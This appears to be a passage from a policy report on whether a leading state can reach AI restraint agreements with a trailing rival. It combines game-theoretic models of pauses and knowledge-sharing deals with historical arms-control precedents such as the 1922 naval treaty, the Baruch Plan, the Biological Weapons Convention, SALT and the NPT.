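The draft's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A decade earlier, US intelligence had judged several countries capable of building a bomb within ten years, which gave Washington and Moscow a reason to offer something. Most other states were far enough from a bomb that help with nuclear energy was attractive. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was this kind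 of bargain and argues that the US was not committed to helping the states that signed. The nuclear powers also already had their weapons, whereas the trailing state in an AI deal would be helping its rival develop advanced AI first.

In exchange for older American technology, China would have to accept that the US will certainly reach transformative AI first and that China will be permanently worse off as a result. This is the least plausible part of the scheme as an agreement between Washington and Beijing. In the model, China accepts because it would probably lose anyway and would save the resources it would have spent trying. But a government that cares above all about survival might prefer a 24% chance of being first to no chance. However, Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes survive even if one side can hide its cheating, and that sharing knowledge can keep rivals to a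 deal in some cases where money cannot.

### A pause that leaves the lead in place

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the opposite conclusion about the leading state. In their model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that pauses takes every precaution and never loses control of what it builds. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of *C*.

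If both states make the same choice, the leading state's chance of winning is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is how unpredictable the contest is. Precautions slow a state down, so racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as 0.15 of extra capability. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the lead is 0.2. The trailing state has a 12% chance of winning if both pause. If it alone races, the effective lead shrinks to 0.05 and its chance rises to 38%. (These units of capability do not correspond to months or to Stafford and Trager's steps.)

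Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ, here 1.5. Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is at least as good when

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *Q* − 1.

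The lead enters both formulas only through *Q*. A state that would probably lose a fair contest has more to gain from speed, so it takes a greater danger to make it pause. With the winner taking everything (*W* = 1), the thresholds are:

| | Rival's chance at equal pace | Minimum *C* to pause if rival pauses | Minimum *C* to pause if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either state at parity | 50% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
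| Leading state, lead of 0.2 | 12% | −0.38 | 1.35 |
| Trailing state, lead of 0.2 | 88% | 3.56 | 16.4 |

At parity, each state will join a mutual pause if it thinks the harm from losing control would be at least about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. With a lead of 0.2, the leading state's threshold is below zero, so it will join even if losing control would do no harm beyond spoiling its victory. Racing would raise its chance of winning from 88% to 97%, but 15% of those wins would end in loss of control, so its chance of a safe win would fall to about 83%.

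The trailing state moves the other way. Its threshold more than doubles, from 1.59 to 3.56, and this can ruin a pause that would have been possible at parity. Suppose both governments put *C* at 2. The payoffs, with the leading state's first where there is a lead, are:

| First state | Second state | At parity | With a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Pauses | Races | −0.06, 0.45 | 0.51, 0.21 |
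| Races | Pauses | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.53, −0.26 |
| Races | Races | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.45, −0.20 |

When the two states are level, they face a trust dilemma. Each prefers to pause if the other pauses (a payoff of 0.50 against 0.45 for racing) and to race if the other races (0.125 against −0.06 for pausing). When one state leads, it prefers to pause and the trailing state prefers to race, regardless of what the other does. The only stable outcome is then that the leading state pauses and the trailing state exploits this by racing.

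Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds" by which outcomes are stable. In Preemption, both states race. Trust is the trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races. In Safe Harmony, only a joint pause is stable. At parity, as *C* increases, Preemption gives way to Trust at 1.59 and Trust to Safe Harmony at 8.86. With a lead of 0.2, Preemption gives way to Subversion at 1.35 and Subversion to Safe Harmony at 3.56.

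The effect of a lead therefore depends on how much danger the two governments see. If they put *C* at 2 or 3, the lead prevents a pause they could have agreed on as equals. If they put it at 5, the lead helps, because equals would still need to trust each other, whereas a leading state would pause regardless and the trailing state would then want to follow. At a lead of 0.2, even Subversion is safer than a joint race, with about a 6% chance of losing control compared with 15%.

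The result also depends on how predictable the contest is and on the winner's advantage. Raising σ to 0.2 makes the contest less predictable and lowers the trailing state's threshold from 3.56 to 1.57, so at a *C* of 2 it will join the pause. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula someone always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about who wins. With σ back at 0.1 and *C* still at 2, the trailing state joins if it can count on a safe defeat being worth at least about a third as much as a safe win.

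Nobody knows what value either government puts on *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. These are reasonable evidence of growing concern, but they cannot show whether Beijing thinks loss of control would be twice or four times as bad as a safe win is good, and in the example that difference determines whether a pause succeeds.

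### Why the two models disagree

The two models differ in what the leading state gives up. In Stafford and Trager's deal, it continues to develop AI and pays its rival not to. The payment removes the threat from the rival, but that threat is small when the leading state is far ahead, so it stops paying. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leading state pays nothing and gives up only some speed. A state that is far ahead has more speed than it needs, and it will probably still win if both states pause.

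Their "moratorium" is odd because a joint pause in the model still produces a winner, and with a lead of 0.2 the leading state wins 88% of the time. It resembles a promise to develop superintelligence carefully more than a promise not to develop it. The kind of halt that Scher and colleagues want, by contrast, would deny the leading state the victory it expects.

The result changes if the model treats the agreement as a joint pause during which nobody gets superintelligence. Suppose each state values the pause at *h*. If one state breaks it and races, the other resumes careful development, and the chances of winning are the same as before. With *C* at 2, a state at parity would break the pause if *h* were below 0.45. The leading state would break it if *h* were below 0.53, and the trailing state only if *h* were below 0.21. The lead now makes the leading state harder to keep in the agreement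 than the trailing state. A government that is ahead could therefore sincerely support a careful race and oppose a real halt.

The models also differ on the trailing state. As it falls further behind, it becomes more willing to accept a deal in Stafford and Trager's model, but needs to see more danger before it will pause in Roussel and colleagues' model. Part of the reason is that doing research reduces a state's payoff in Stafford and Trager's model but not in Roussel and colleagues'. In the latter, with *C* at 2, racing against a pausing leader gains the trailing state about 0.09 when the lead is 0.2, 0.02 when it is 0.4 and less than 0.01 when it is 0.6. A very distant rival would still race, but for almost no benefit. If racing reduced its payoff by even 0.03, the trailing state would pause at a lead of 0.4, much as a hopeless laggard does.

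Combining the models suggests how the two states could avoid Subversion. With a lead of 0.2, the trailing state gains 0.09 by exploiting the pause, while the leading state loses 0.37. The leading state could therefore concede something worth 0.2 to keep its rival in the pause, and both would be better off. As in Stafford and Trager's model, it would have a reason to continue the concession only while the rival could still do damage.

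Stafford and Trager also place the danger at a different point than Roussel and colleagues do. They place it in accidents during research and treat transformative AI itself as safe for whoever gets it, while Roussel and colleagues place all of it in the final system. If Roussel and colleagues are right about this, paying a rival to stay out would still leave the world exposed to danger from the leading state's system, although a leading state without competition might take more care.

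Both the US and China have to agree, and the same lead can push them in opposite directions. Its effect also depends on what they would be agreeing to. For example, the American chip rule of November 2026 is likely to widen the gap. Stafford and Trager's account implies that this would make Beijing more willing to accept a knowledge-sharing deal and Washington less willing to offer one. The account of Roussel and colleagues implies that Washington would lose less from a careful pause, but that Beijing might be more tempted to exploit it.

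### When the lead changes

We can learn little from either model about how restraint changes a lead. Stafford and Trager's deal holds the lead constant, and Roussel and colleagues have each state choose only once. But a leading state that slows down will usually lose some of its lead, and it has to consider what happens afterwards.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival that starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leading state's ideas. Gan assumes that if the leading state halts, the rival takes 12 months to catch up, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catching up takes longer than the original lead because the rival has fewer ideas to absorb as the gap closes and relies increasingly on its own slower research. For both figures to hold, 81% of the rival's initial progress must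 come from the leading state's ideas.

If that share is anywhere near right for China, the US has more room to slow down than a lead of seven to nine months suggests. In Gan's scenario the leading state could stay in front indefinitely by spending just under 1% of its compute on making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. It would still be giving something up, because the rival would draw closer and would need less time to overtake it if it later stopped altogether. Scher and colleagues' guess for how long a Chinese company would need to catch up is also only half of Gan's figure. (Gan finds, too, that cheating is harder to deter when rivals are nearly equal.)

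In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a model of two firms that can change speed at any moment, the leader may deliberately let its lead disappear. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the US and China. AI safety methods improve at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of those methods, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

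Fudenberg and Koh look for strategies that neither firm wants to abandon. In the cooperative one, the trailing firm always races until it is level. The leading firm may wait for it, and once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety does. Joint restraint therefore begins after the lead has gone. If safety methods are very far behind, the leading firm doesn't wait, because it would lose too much by pausing long enough for them to catch up, and the pause would be dangerous while it lasted.

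The leading firm's decision depends on how it expects both firms to behave once the other has caught up. In one example, the leading firm is exactly at the limit of what is safe and the trailing firm is a little way behind. If both will keep to a safe pace once they are level, the leading firm is right to slow down now. If the trailing firm will race whatever happens, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leading firm and racing at once is worth 0.3448. The difference is tiny, but it means that a firm that expects no cooperation later will not use its lead for safety.

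Which expectation is reasonable depends on how dangerous the race is. When the danger is low and two firms start level, neither can sustain permanent restraint. When the danger is intermediate, both racing and restraint are stable, as in a trust dilemma. When the danger is high enough, a leading firm gains by slowing briefly even if its rival always races, so a permanent race is no longer stable. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, partly because firms that advance only as fast as safety research then give up less growth.

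A state might be more reluctant than a firm to let a rival catch up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose some profit when the other catches up, but they don't fear being conquered. If a government thinks parity would be dangerous in itself, the cooperative strategy requires it to give up its main protection before it gets anything in return.

### Misjudged leads and third parties

States in both main models know exactly how far apart they are. In practice they may disagree, as CAISI and DeepSeek did over how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was. Suppose the true gap in Stafford and Trager's example is two steps, so that a deal is possible. The trailing state will refuse if it believes it is only one step behind, and the leading state will refuse if it believes it is three steps ahead. Either state can therefore prevent a deal that would benefit both by overestimating its own position by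 one step.

Mistaken beliefs about the lead can also make agreement more likely. In the other model, with *C* at 2 and a true lead of 0.2, a trailing state that wrongly believes it is level with its rival will join a pause if it expects the rival to pause. If it learns the true gap, it will want to race, which would end the agreement.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a similar ambiguity in a model of states competing to use a dangerous new military technology. Revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on whether it shows them to be close together or far apart. According to the 2024 version, a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety. A state that learns it is far behind may give up the race, which lowers the risk. These results concern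 how recklessly states race, not whether they would sign a treaty.

A third competitor complicates agreement. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), show that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Their model is about companies, but Roussel and colleagues also expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. A leading state that shares knowledge would have another rival to keep out of the race. That rival might be closer to the leader or further behind than the first, and terms that suit a country two steps behind could be too generous for one five steps behind and not generous enough for one that has almost caught up.

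## What did arms rivals agree to when one side was ahead?

Nobody has tested these models on real governments, but past arms races offer a rough check. Four times in the twentieth century, governments discussed limits on a weapon while the United States had some kind of lead: battleships in 1921, the atomic bomb in 1946, biological weapons from 1969, and long-range missiles in the talks that ended in 1972. All of these led to treaties except the talks on the atomic bomb, where the American lead was largest.

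### Battleships, 1921–22

After the First World War the US, Britain and Japan were all building new capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which people then measured naval power. Britain had the strongest fleet. The Japanese delegation put the ratio of existing British, US and Japanese strength at 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. But the US had 15 new capital ships under way and an economy that could keep building after the others had run out of money, so its lead was in the fleet it could have in ten years.

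President Warren Harding and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Conference in November 1921. Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, called for a halt of at least ten years to the building of capital ships, and Hughes stunned the delegates by naming the ones that each country should scrap. The US offered to give up the most, 30 ships by the count of The Spectator (1921), including new ones on which it had already spent more than $330 million. The final limits appear in the treaty text, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922):

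| | Tons to scrap under Hughes's plan | Treaty limit, capital ships (tons) | Treaty limit, aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 583,375 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 448,928 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France and Italy | Left for later | 175,000 each | 60,000 each |

The Washington Conference set a 5:5:3 ratio for the American, British and Japanese navies. Britain gave up its claim to the largest navy but gained equality with the United States, which could have outbuilt it. Britain and Japan also had strong financial reasons to agree. According to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest, Britain's economy shrank by nearly 10% in 1921, and the Japanese navy was taking almost a third of the national budget.

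Japan was harder to satisfy. Its navy calculated that it needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had reached much the same figure, so they insisted on 60%. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60% in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The freeze covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. Without forward bases, an American fleet would reach Japanese waters in worse condition. Hughes thought he was giving up little because he expected Congress never to pay for the bases.

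Kato also told colleagues that an inferior ratio was to Japan's advantage because it limited two much stronger powers. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, concludes that American building capacity led the other powers to negotiate, even though Congress was unwilling to use all of it. A trailing state can gain from an unequal limit if it expects to fall further behind without one. American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's cables during the talks, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and this helped the Americans find the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

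The treaty stopped the race in battleships but shifted some of it to cruisers. Each navy could build as many cruisers as it liked, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. Japan soon led the world in designing heavy cruisers. A conference in 1927 failed to limit cruisers. Another in 1930 gave Japan 69.75% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers. By 1935 Japan was demanding equality with the United States and Britain, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of the talks.

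Costlow argues that the treaties left the US and Britain slow to rearm, which gave Japan a reason to strike in 1941 before they caught up. Even if so, the US might not have built a stronger fleet without the treaties. Congress had pressed for the conference because it wanted to spend less on ships, and for years afterwards it did not build even up to the treaty limits.

### The atomic bomb, 1946

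In 1946 only the US had atomic bombs, and it still had fewer than 20 in 1947. American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too primitive and Soviet uranium too poor for that. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

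Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how the American proposal changed before it reached the United Nations. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread those plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed no state would begin the new race far ahead. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose as his negotiator, gave the authority a smaller role and added tougher terms. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered a few days later with a plan that put the steps in the reverse order:

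| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The US gives them up at the end | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Oversight | An international authority manages or inspects atomic work | Two committees under the Security Council |
| Violators | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state's own law applies, and the veto stays |

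Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's sequence as a hidden American veto, because the US could learn where the Soviet mines and laboratories were and then abandon the process while it still had all its bombs. American bombers could also have used that information to choose targets. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Moscow held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the US would have disarmed first and then relied on inspections that did not yet exist, under a council in which the Soviet Union could block any action.

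Bush had proposed a staged approach in 1945, but trading a few bombs for a few mines at a time would have been difficult. A country could rebuild the bombs it dismantled but could not hide a mine again after revealing it. The stockpile was also too small to divide into many instalments. Baruch, meanwhile, spent much of his effort on abolishing the veto. Critics said this would make little difference because other states could go to war with a violator whatever the Security Council decided.

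Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the failure besides the order of steps. By the middle of 1946, the US administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb project. Both governments probably had deadlock preferences, as defined earlier. In the final vote in December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

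### Biological weapons, 1969–72

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the US would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for other countries to do the same. The American programme dated from the Second World War and had included large field trials in the Pacific. It was certainly among the most advanced in the world, though US officials knew too little about Soviet work to say how far ahead the US was.

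Nixon could give up biological weapons because the US did not need them. His advisers doubted that they would be reliable in battle, and nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Biological weapons are also much cheaper to produce than nuclear ones, so an American programme that proved them effective would have helped poorer countries more than the US. Nixon continued research on biological defences and kept most of the chemical arsenal.

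Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same agreement, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

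The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's main research organisation, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

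The outcome resembles the "Subversion" world of Roussel and colleagues, in which the leading state holds back and its rival races. In their model, the leading state can hold back because it will probably win anyway, whereas Nixon could do so because losing would hardly have mattered while the US had nuclear weapons. For the same reason, he could sign a treaty that nobody could enforce. Few if any parts of frontier AI seem similarly dispensable to either Washington or Beijing, although some narrow military uses might be.

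### Missiles and missile defence, 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced two agreements in May 1972. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles. The US had stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967, and the Soviet Union had since overtaken it. These were the numbers, using American estimates for the Soviet side:

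| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, in service or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Maximum submarine launchers if a state retired older ones | 710 | 950 |
| Interceptors allowed by the ABM Treaty | 200 at two sites | 200 at two sites |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* puts the Soviet advantage in launchers at three to two. That is right for land-based missiles, but the ratio was closer to 1.4 to one when submarine-launched missiles are included. Historians still call this rough parity because SALT I left out the areas in which the US was ahead. It did not cover bombers, and the US had about three times as many. It also let both sides put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. Only the US had started doing this, in 1970, so it had more than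 twice as many strategic warheads despite having fewer launchers.

Each side therefore made only modest concessions. The US accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, but it had no plans to add any during the agreement's five years. The Soviet Union stopped an ongoing build-up.

The ABM Treaty was more of a sacrifice, at least on paper, because each side agreed to leave nearly all of its territory undefended against missiles. Many of its supporters believed that defences fuelled the missile race, because a state that feared its missiles would not get through would build more of them. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, emphasises another American motive. Soviet engineers were making rapid progress, while Congress would not pay for a comparable American system. The treaty held the Soviet Union to about the level that Congress would fund, and let the US keep testing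 until its technology improved.

The freeze did little to slow the growth in warheads. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center paper based on American records, concludes that SALT I improved relations but spurred the arms race and led to a sizeable build-up. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple warheads in 1973. Its missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads, so the US soon began to worry about a gap that had once favoured it. The ABM Treaty lasted until the US withdrew in 2002.

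### Parity, or advantage by other means?

A common reading of the Cold War is that rivals can limit arms only once they are level, because equal limits are then the obvious terms and neither side has to give up its chance of catching up. The record partly supports this. Maurer notes that the Soviet Union repeatedly rejected American proposals while it was behind, and signed the 1963 test ban only after catching up in atmospheric testing. SALT succeeded once the Soviet Union was approaching the American numbers. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that parity in both nuclear and conventional forces could have made a symmetric bargain easier to find in 1946, though they list such parity among several distant possibilities.

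The other two cases fit badly. Japan signed for three-fifths of the American tonnage, and its later demand for parity broke up the naval treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention began with a decision by one government and would have suited the US at almost any level of Soviet capability. Even SALT was equal only if the US lead in warheads is counted as making up for the Soviet lead in launchers.

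Maurer (2022) argues in *Competitive Arms Control*, drawing on newly opened archives, that American officials under Nixon used arms control to compete with the Soviet Union. They sought limits where the Soviet Union was strong, or soon would be, and avoided them where the US was strong. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, privately assured Nixon that the US could stay ahead under SALT I by making its missiles more accurate, at small cost. In Maurer's account, parity still helped, partly because American leaders could describe an agreement as fair when the numbers were close, even if it favoured the US in other ways.

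There are reasons to be cautious about this account. Laird had to reassure a competitive president and then win over sceptical senators, so he had good reason to stress American advantages. The government was also divided. *Diverting the Arms Race* describes a struggle between the White House and the US arms control agency over multiple warheads, and treats the failure to limit them as Nixon and Kissinger's mistake. Leaving them unlimited created a Soviet threat within a few years, so the policy is a poor example of successful competition. Maurer concedes that for a time the larger Soviet missiles generally offset American improvements.

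There is also a risk that the theory explains too much. Maurer counts the Baruch Plan as competitive arms control as well, an attempt to freeze the race while the US was ahead, and says that such early efforts failed because they were too transparent. If American self-interest lay behind both the failure of 1946 and the success of 1972, it cannot explain the difference between them. What the other side received looks more useful:

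| Case | American position | What the rival got |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Ahead in building capacity, behind Britain in ships afloat | Britain got equality, and Japan got a Pacific with few American bases |
| Atomic bomb | Monopoly | A promise of American disarmament at the end |
| Biological weapons | Probably ahead | American disarmament at once |
| Missiles | Ahead in warheads and bombers, behind in launchers | More launchers, recognition as an equal and a limit on American defences |

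When the two sides reached a treaty, the side that was behind got something it valued at or near the start. It helped that the two sides valued things differently. Hughes thought the Pacific bases would never be built and Kato thought them vital, so both could leave Washington believing they had done well. In 1946 the atomic bomb was the only thing that mattered to both the US and Soviet governments, and the US already had it.

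### How much four cases can tell us

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch episode is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how officials reasoned instead of relying on the result. Adding three more cases provides limited extra evidence. The US was a party to all of them, and Nixon was president for two that ended within weeks of each other. Other causes also affected the outcomes, such as the recession of 1921 and Stalin's determination to have a bomb. We also know far more about American motives than Soviet ones, because historians have had better access to American records. These cases are famous because somebody made a serious proposal. Arms control is rare, and a fair test would have to include the many races in which nobody tried it.

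The naval treaty is enough to show that rivals can agree without parity and that the state with the best prospects may be the one to propose limits. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a leading state will sometimes disarm first. But we cannot use these cases to estimate how the size of a lead affects the odds, such as whether an American lead of nine months in AI makes a deal more likely than a lead of three months.

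These cases are also a weak test of the models in the previous section. Stafford and Trager would expect no agreement when the leading state feels safe, as many American officials did in 1946, and none was reached that year. But in their model the trailing state would have welcomed an offer, and Stalin probably would not have.

### The first bomb and the ten-thousandth

The missile talks may be the most misleading precedent for AI, because by 1972 neither side had much to gain from more warheads. Stafford and Trager distinguish races to build up a stockpile from races to cross a threshold. In a stockpile race between two navies, one more ship changes the balance by 1% if each side has a hundred, but doubles one side's strength if each has only one. Additional warheads lose their value even faster, since a country that can already destroy its enemy after absorbing an attack gains little from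 being able to do so twice. In a race to build a first bomb, by contrast, a state gains nothing until the last breakthrough, which changes its position at once.

Stafford and Trager place AI between the two but nearer to the race for the first bomb. Ordinary progress in AI brings economic and military benefits along the way, and the returns probably diminish more slowly than they do for warheads. There may also be a threshold, perhaps a system that can rapidly improve itself, though nobody knows where it is or whether it exists. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can reliably retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which the value of AI would.

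Parity was fairly comfortable in 1972 because falling slightly behind in launchers did little harm, and a few dozen hidden missiles would not have changed the outcome of a war. Two states that are level just short of a decisive threshold don't have that security. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, evenly matched teams gave up safety altogether. ControlAI, a campaign group, takes SALT as a sign that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of existential importance (*Cold War to Code War*). SALT does show that, but by 1972 both sides already had enough of the weapons they agreed to limit.

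If the first bomb is the better match, the precedent is discouraging, but the timing differs. Baruch and Gromyko negotiated after the US had built the bomb, whereas an AI agreement made today would come before anyone had reached the equivalent point in AI. The closest parallel is the physicist Niels Bohr's attempt in 1944 to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on international control. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking it had gone well, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had mainly raised concern that he might be a security risk. His attempt came in the middle of a war, and the Soviet government was never asked, so we do not know how it would have replied.

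The first bomb also gave the United States less of an advantage than many people had expected. Some American generals, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to use or threaten force before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb, but the public did not want another war. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support international control for a while in 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow. A state might likewise reach some threshold in AI and find that it could not, or would not, use its lead to control its rival. Stafford and Trager expect the winner of an AI race to gain far more. If they are right, both sides would compete harder to be first than the American monopoly of the 1940s suggests.

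Chips make AI look more like the naval race. The US now has a larger lead in computing power than in models, much as it once had a larger lead in shipyards than in ships. A fixed ratio of compute might appeal to Beijing if it expected the gap to grow, as Kato did, but would have little appeal if it expected to close the gap with its own chips. But in 1921, one of the strongest motives for all three governments was to stop paying for battleships. Today, private companies pay for most AI development and hope to profit from it, so a limit would save governments little money and reduce economic growth somewhat.

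Battleships and launchers were also easy to count, and rivals then competed in whatever the treaties left out. A cap on training compute would have the same weakness unless it came with limits on research. Each government would also check which omissions favored the other. Maurer advises American officials to ask how limits on AI and other new technologies could be tailored to keep the US ahead. Chinese officials can read that advice too, so they would have reason to be as wary of any American proposal as the Soviet Union was of Baruch's.

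## What can a leading state offer or threaten to bring a rival in?

A state that would rather race may still accept restraint if its rival rewards it for stopping or threatens to punish it for continuing. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing against a restrained rival brings a payoff of 5 instead of 3. A reward for restraint or a penalty for racing would remove that temptation if it were worth more than 2. But the state has to believe that the reward will keep coming, or that the punishment will stop once it complies, and no higher authority can make a great power keep either promise.

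### Why payments unravel

Suppose the US offers China one large payment to give up frontier AI research. Once China has the money, it can restart the research, and no court can make it return the payment.

Regular payments look safer because the US could stop paying if China cheated, but the US might stop even if China complied. While China does no research, the American lead grows every year and a renewed Chinese effort becomes less of a threat. In Stafford and Trager's model, the most the leading state will pay therefore falls over time. Eventually the trailing state may be so far behind that it would not race even without the money, so the leading state can stop paying.

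The trailing state can foresee this, and it does better to resume racing shortly before that point, while it still has some chance of winning. The leading state can foresee that too, so it stops paying earlier, which gives the trailing state a reason to leave earlier still. By this logic, the two never make the deal, although both would have preferred it to a race. The deal fails because one side will later have a reason to break it, which is known as a commitment problem.

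Payments can work if discoveries are rare, because a leading state that is one discovery away from safety may go on paying for years, and the trailing state may be content with that. If discoveries come quickly, the trailing state can predict fairly well when the money will stop. Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary discoveries are frequent but the transformative one is a long way off, payments fail where sharing knowledge would succeed. Ordinary progress in AI is fast, but people disagree about how far off the transformative system is.

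Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the gap constant. The trailing state can always go back to racing, so the leading state has a lasting reason to keep its word. But the deal works only because the rival remains dangerous, which many governments would find hard to accept. If the deal collapsed for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government, the leading state would also be more exposed than if it had offered money, because the rival would then have fallen further behind.

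The leading state also has to worry that its rival will take the knowledge and do research in secret. That research could win the rival the race, and if it fails, the rival still receives its regular share of American discoveries. When Stafford and Trager added this possibility to their model, cheating benefited the rival in some cases, and the leading state then refused the deal from the start. Cheating did not benefit the rival, even though the leading state could not inspect anything, when the end of the race was far off or when accidents, which would also expose the secret work, were likely or damaging.

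The trailing state worries, conversely, that the leading state will hide its best discoveries. It could help if the leading state shared one step of knowledge at fixed intervals, regardless of its recent progress. This arrangement is fragile because after a run of bad luck the leading state may have nothing left to share, and its rival cannot tell bad luck from cheating. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice a leading state might simply release all its research up to a certain date.

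### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known exchange of technology for restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear powers and forbids every other member to have nuclear weapons. Four of its articles contain the main promises:

| Article | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| II | States without nuclear weapons | Not to make or acquire them |
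| III | States without nuclear weapons | To accept international inspections, which must not hamper their economic development |
| IV | All members | To help one another with peaceful nuclear technology |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament |

The US and the Soviet Union at first wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to do little more than ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Other governments objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it, and from 1967 the superpowers revised the draft to win them over. Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Even Dane Swango, who denies that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint, accepts that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies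 demanded something in return for joining.

For some years, however, a state could get the technology without giving up the bomb, because the US also helped some countries outside the treaty. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 led most of the large suppliers to start requiring their customers to join nonproliferation agreements. Stafford and Trager cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons's finding that this persuaded some states to sign the NPT. The US later attached stricter conditions to some of its own deals. Its 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates required that country to give up making nuclear fuel, a process that can bring a state very close to having a weapon, and a later agreement with Taiwan did the same (Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*).

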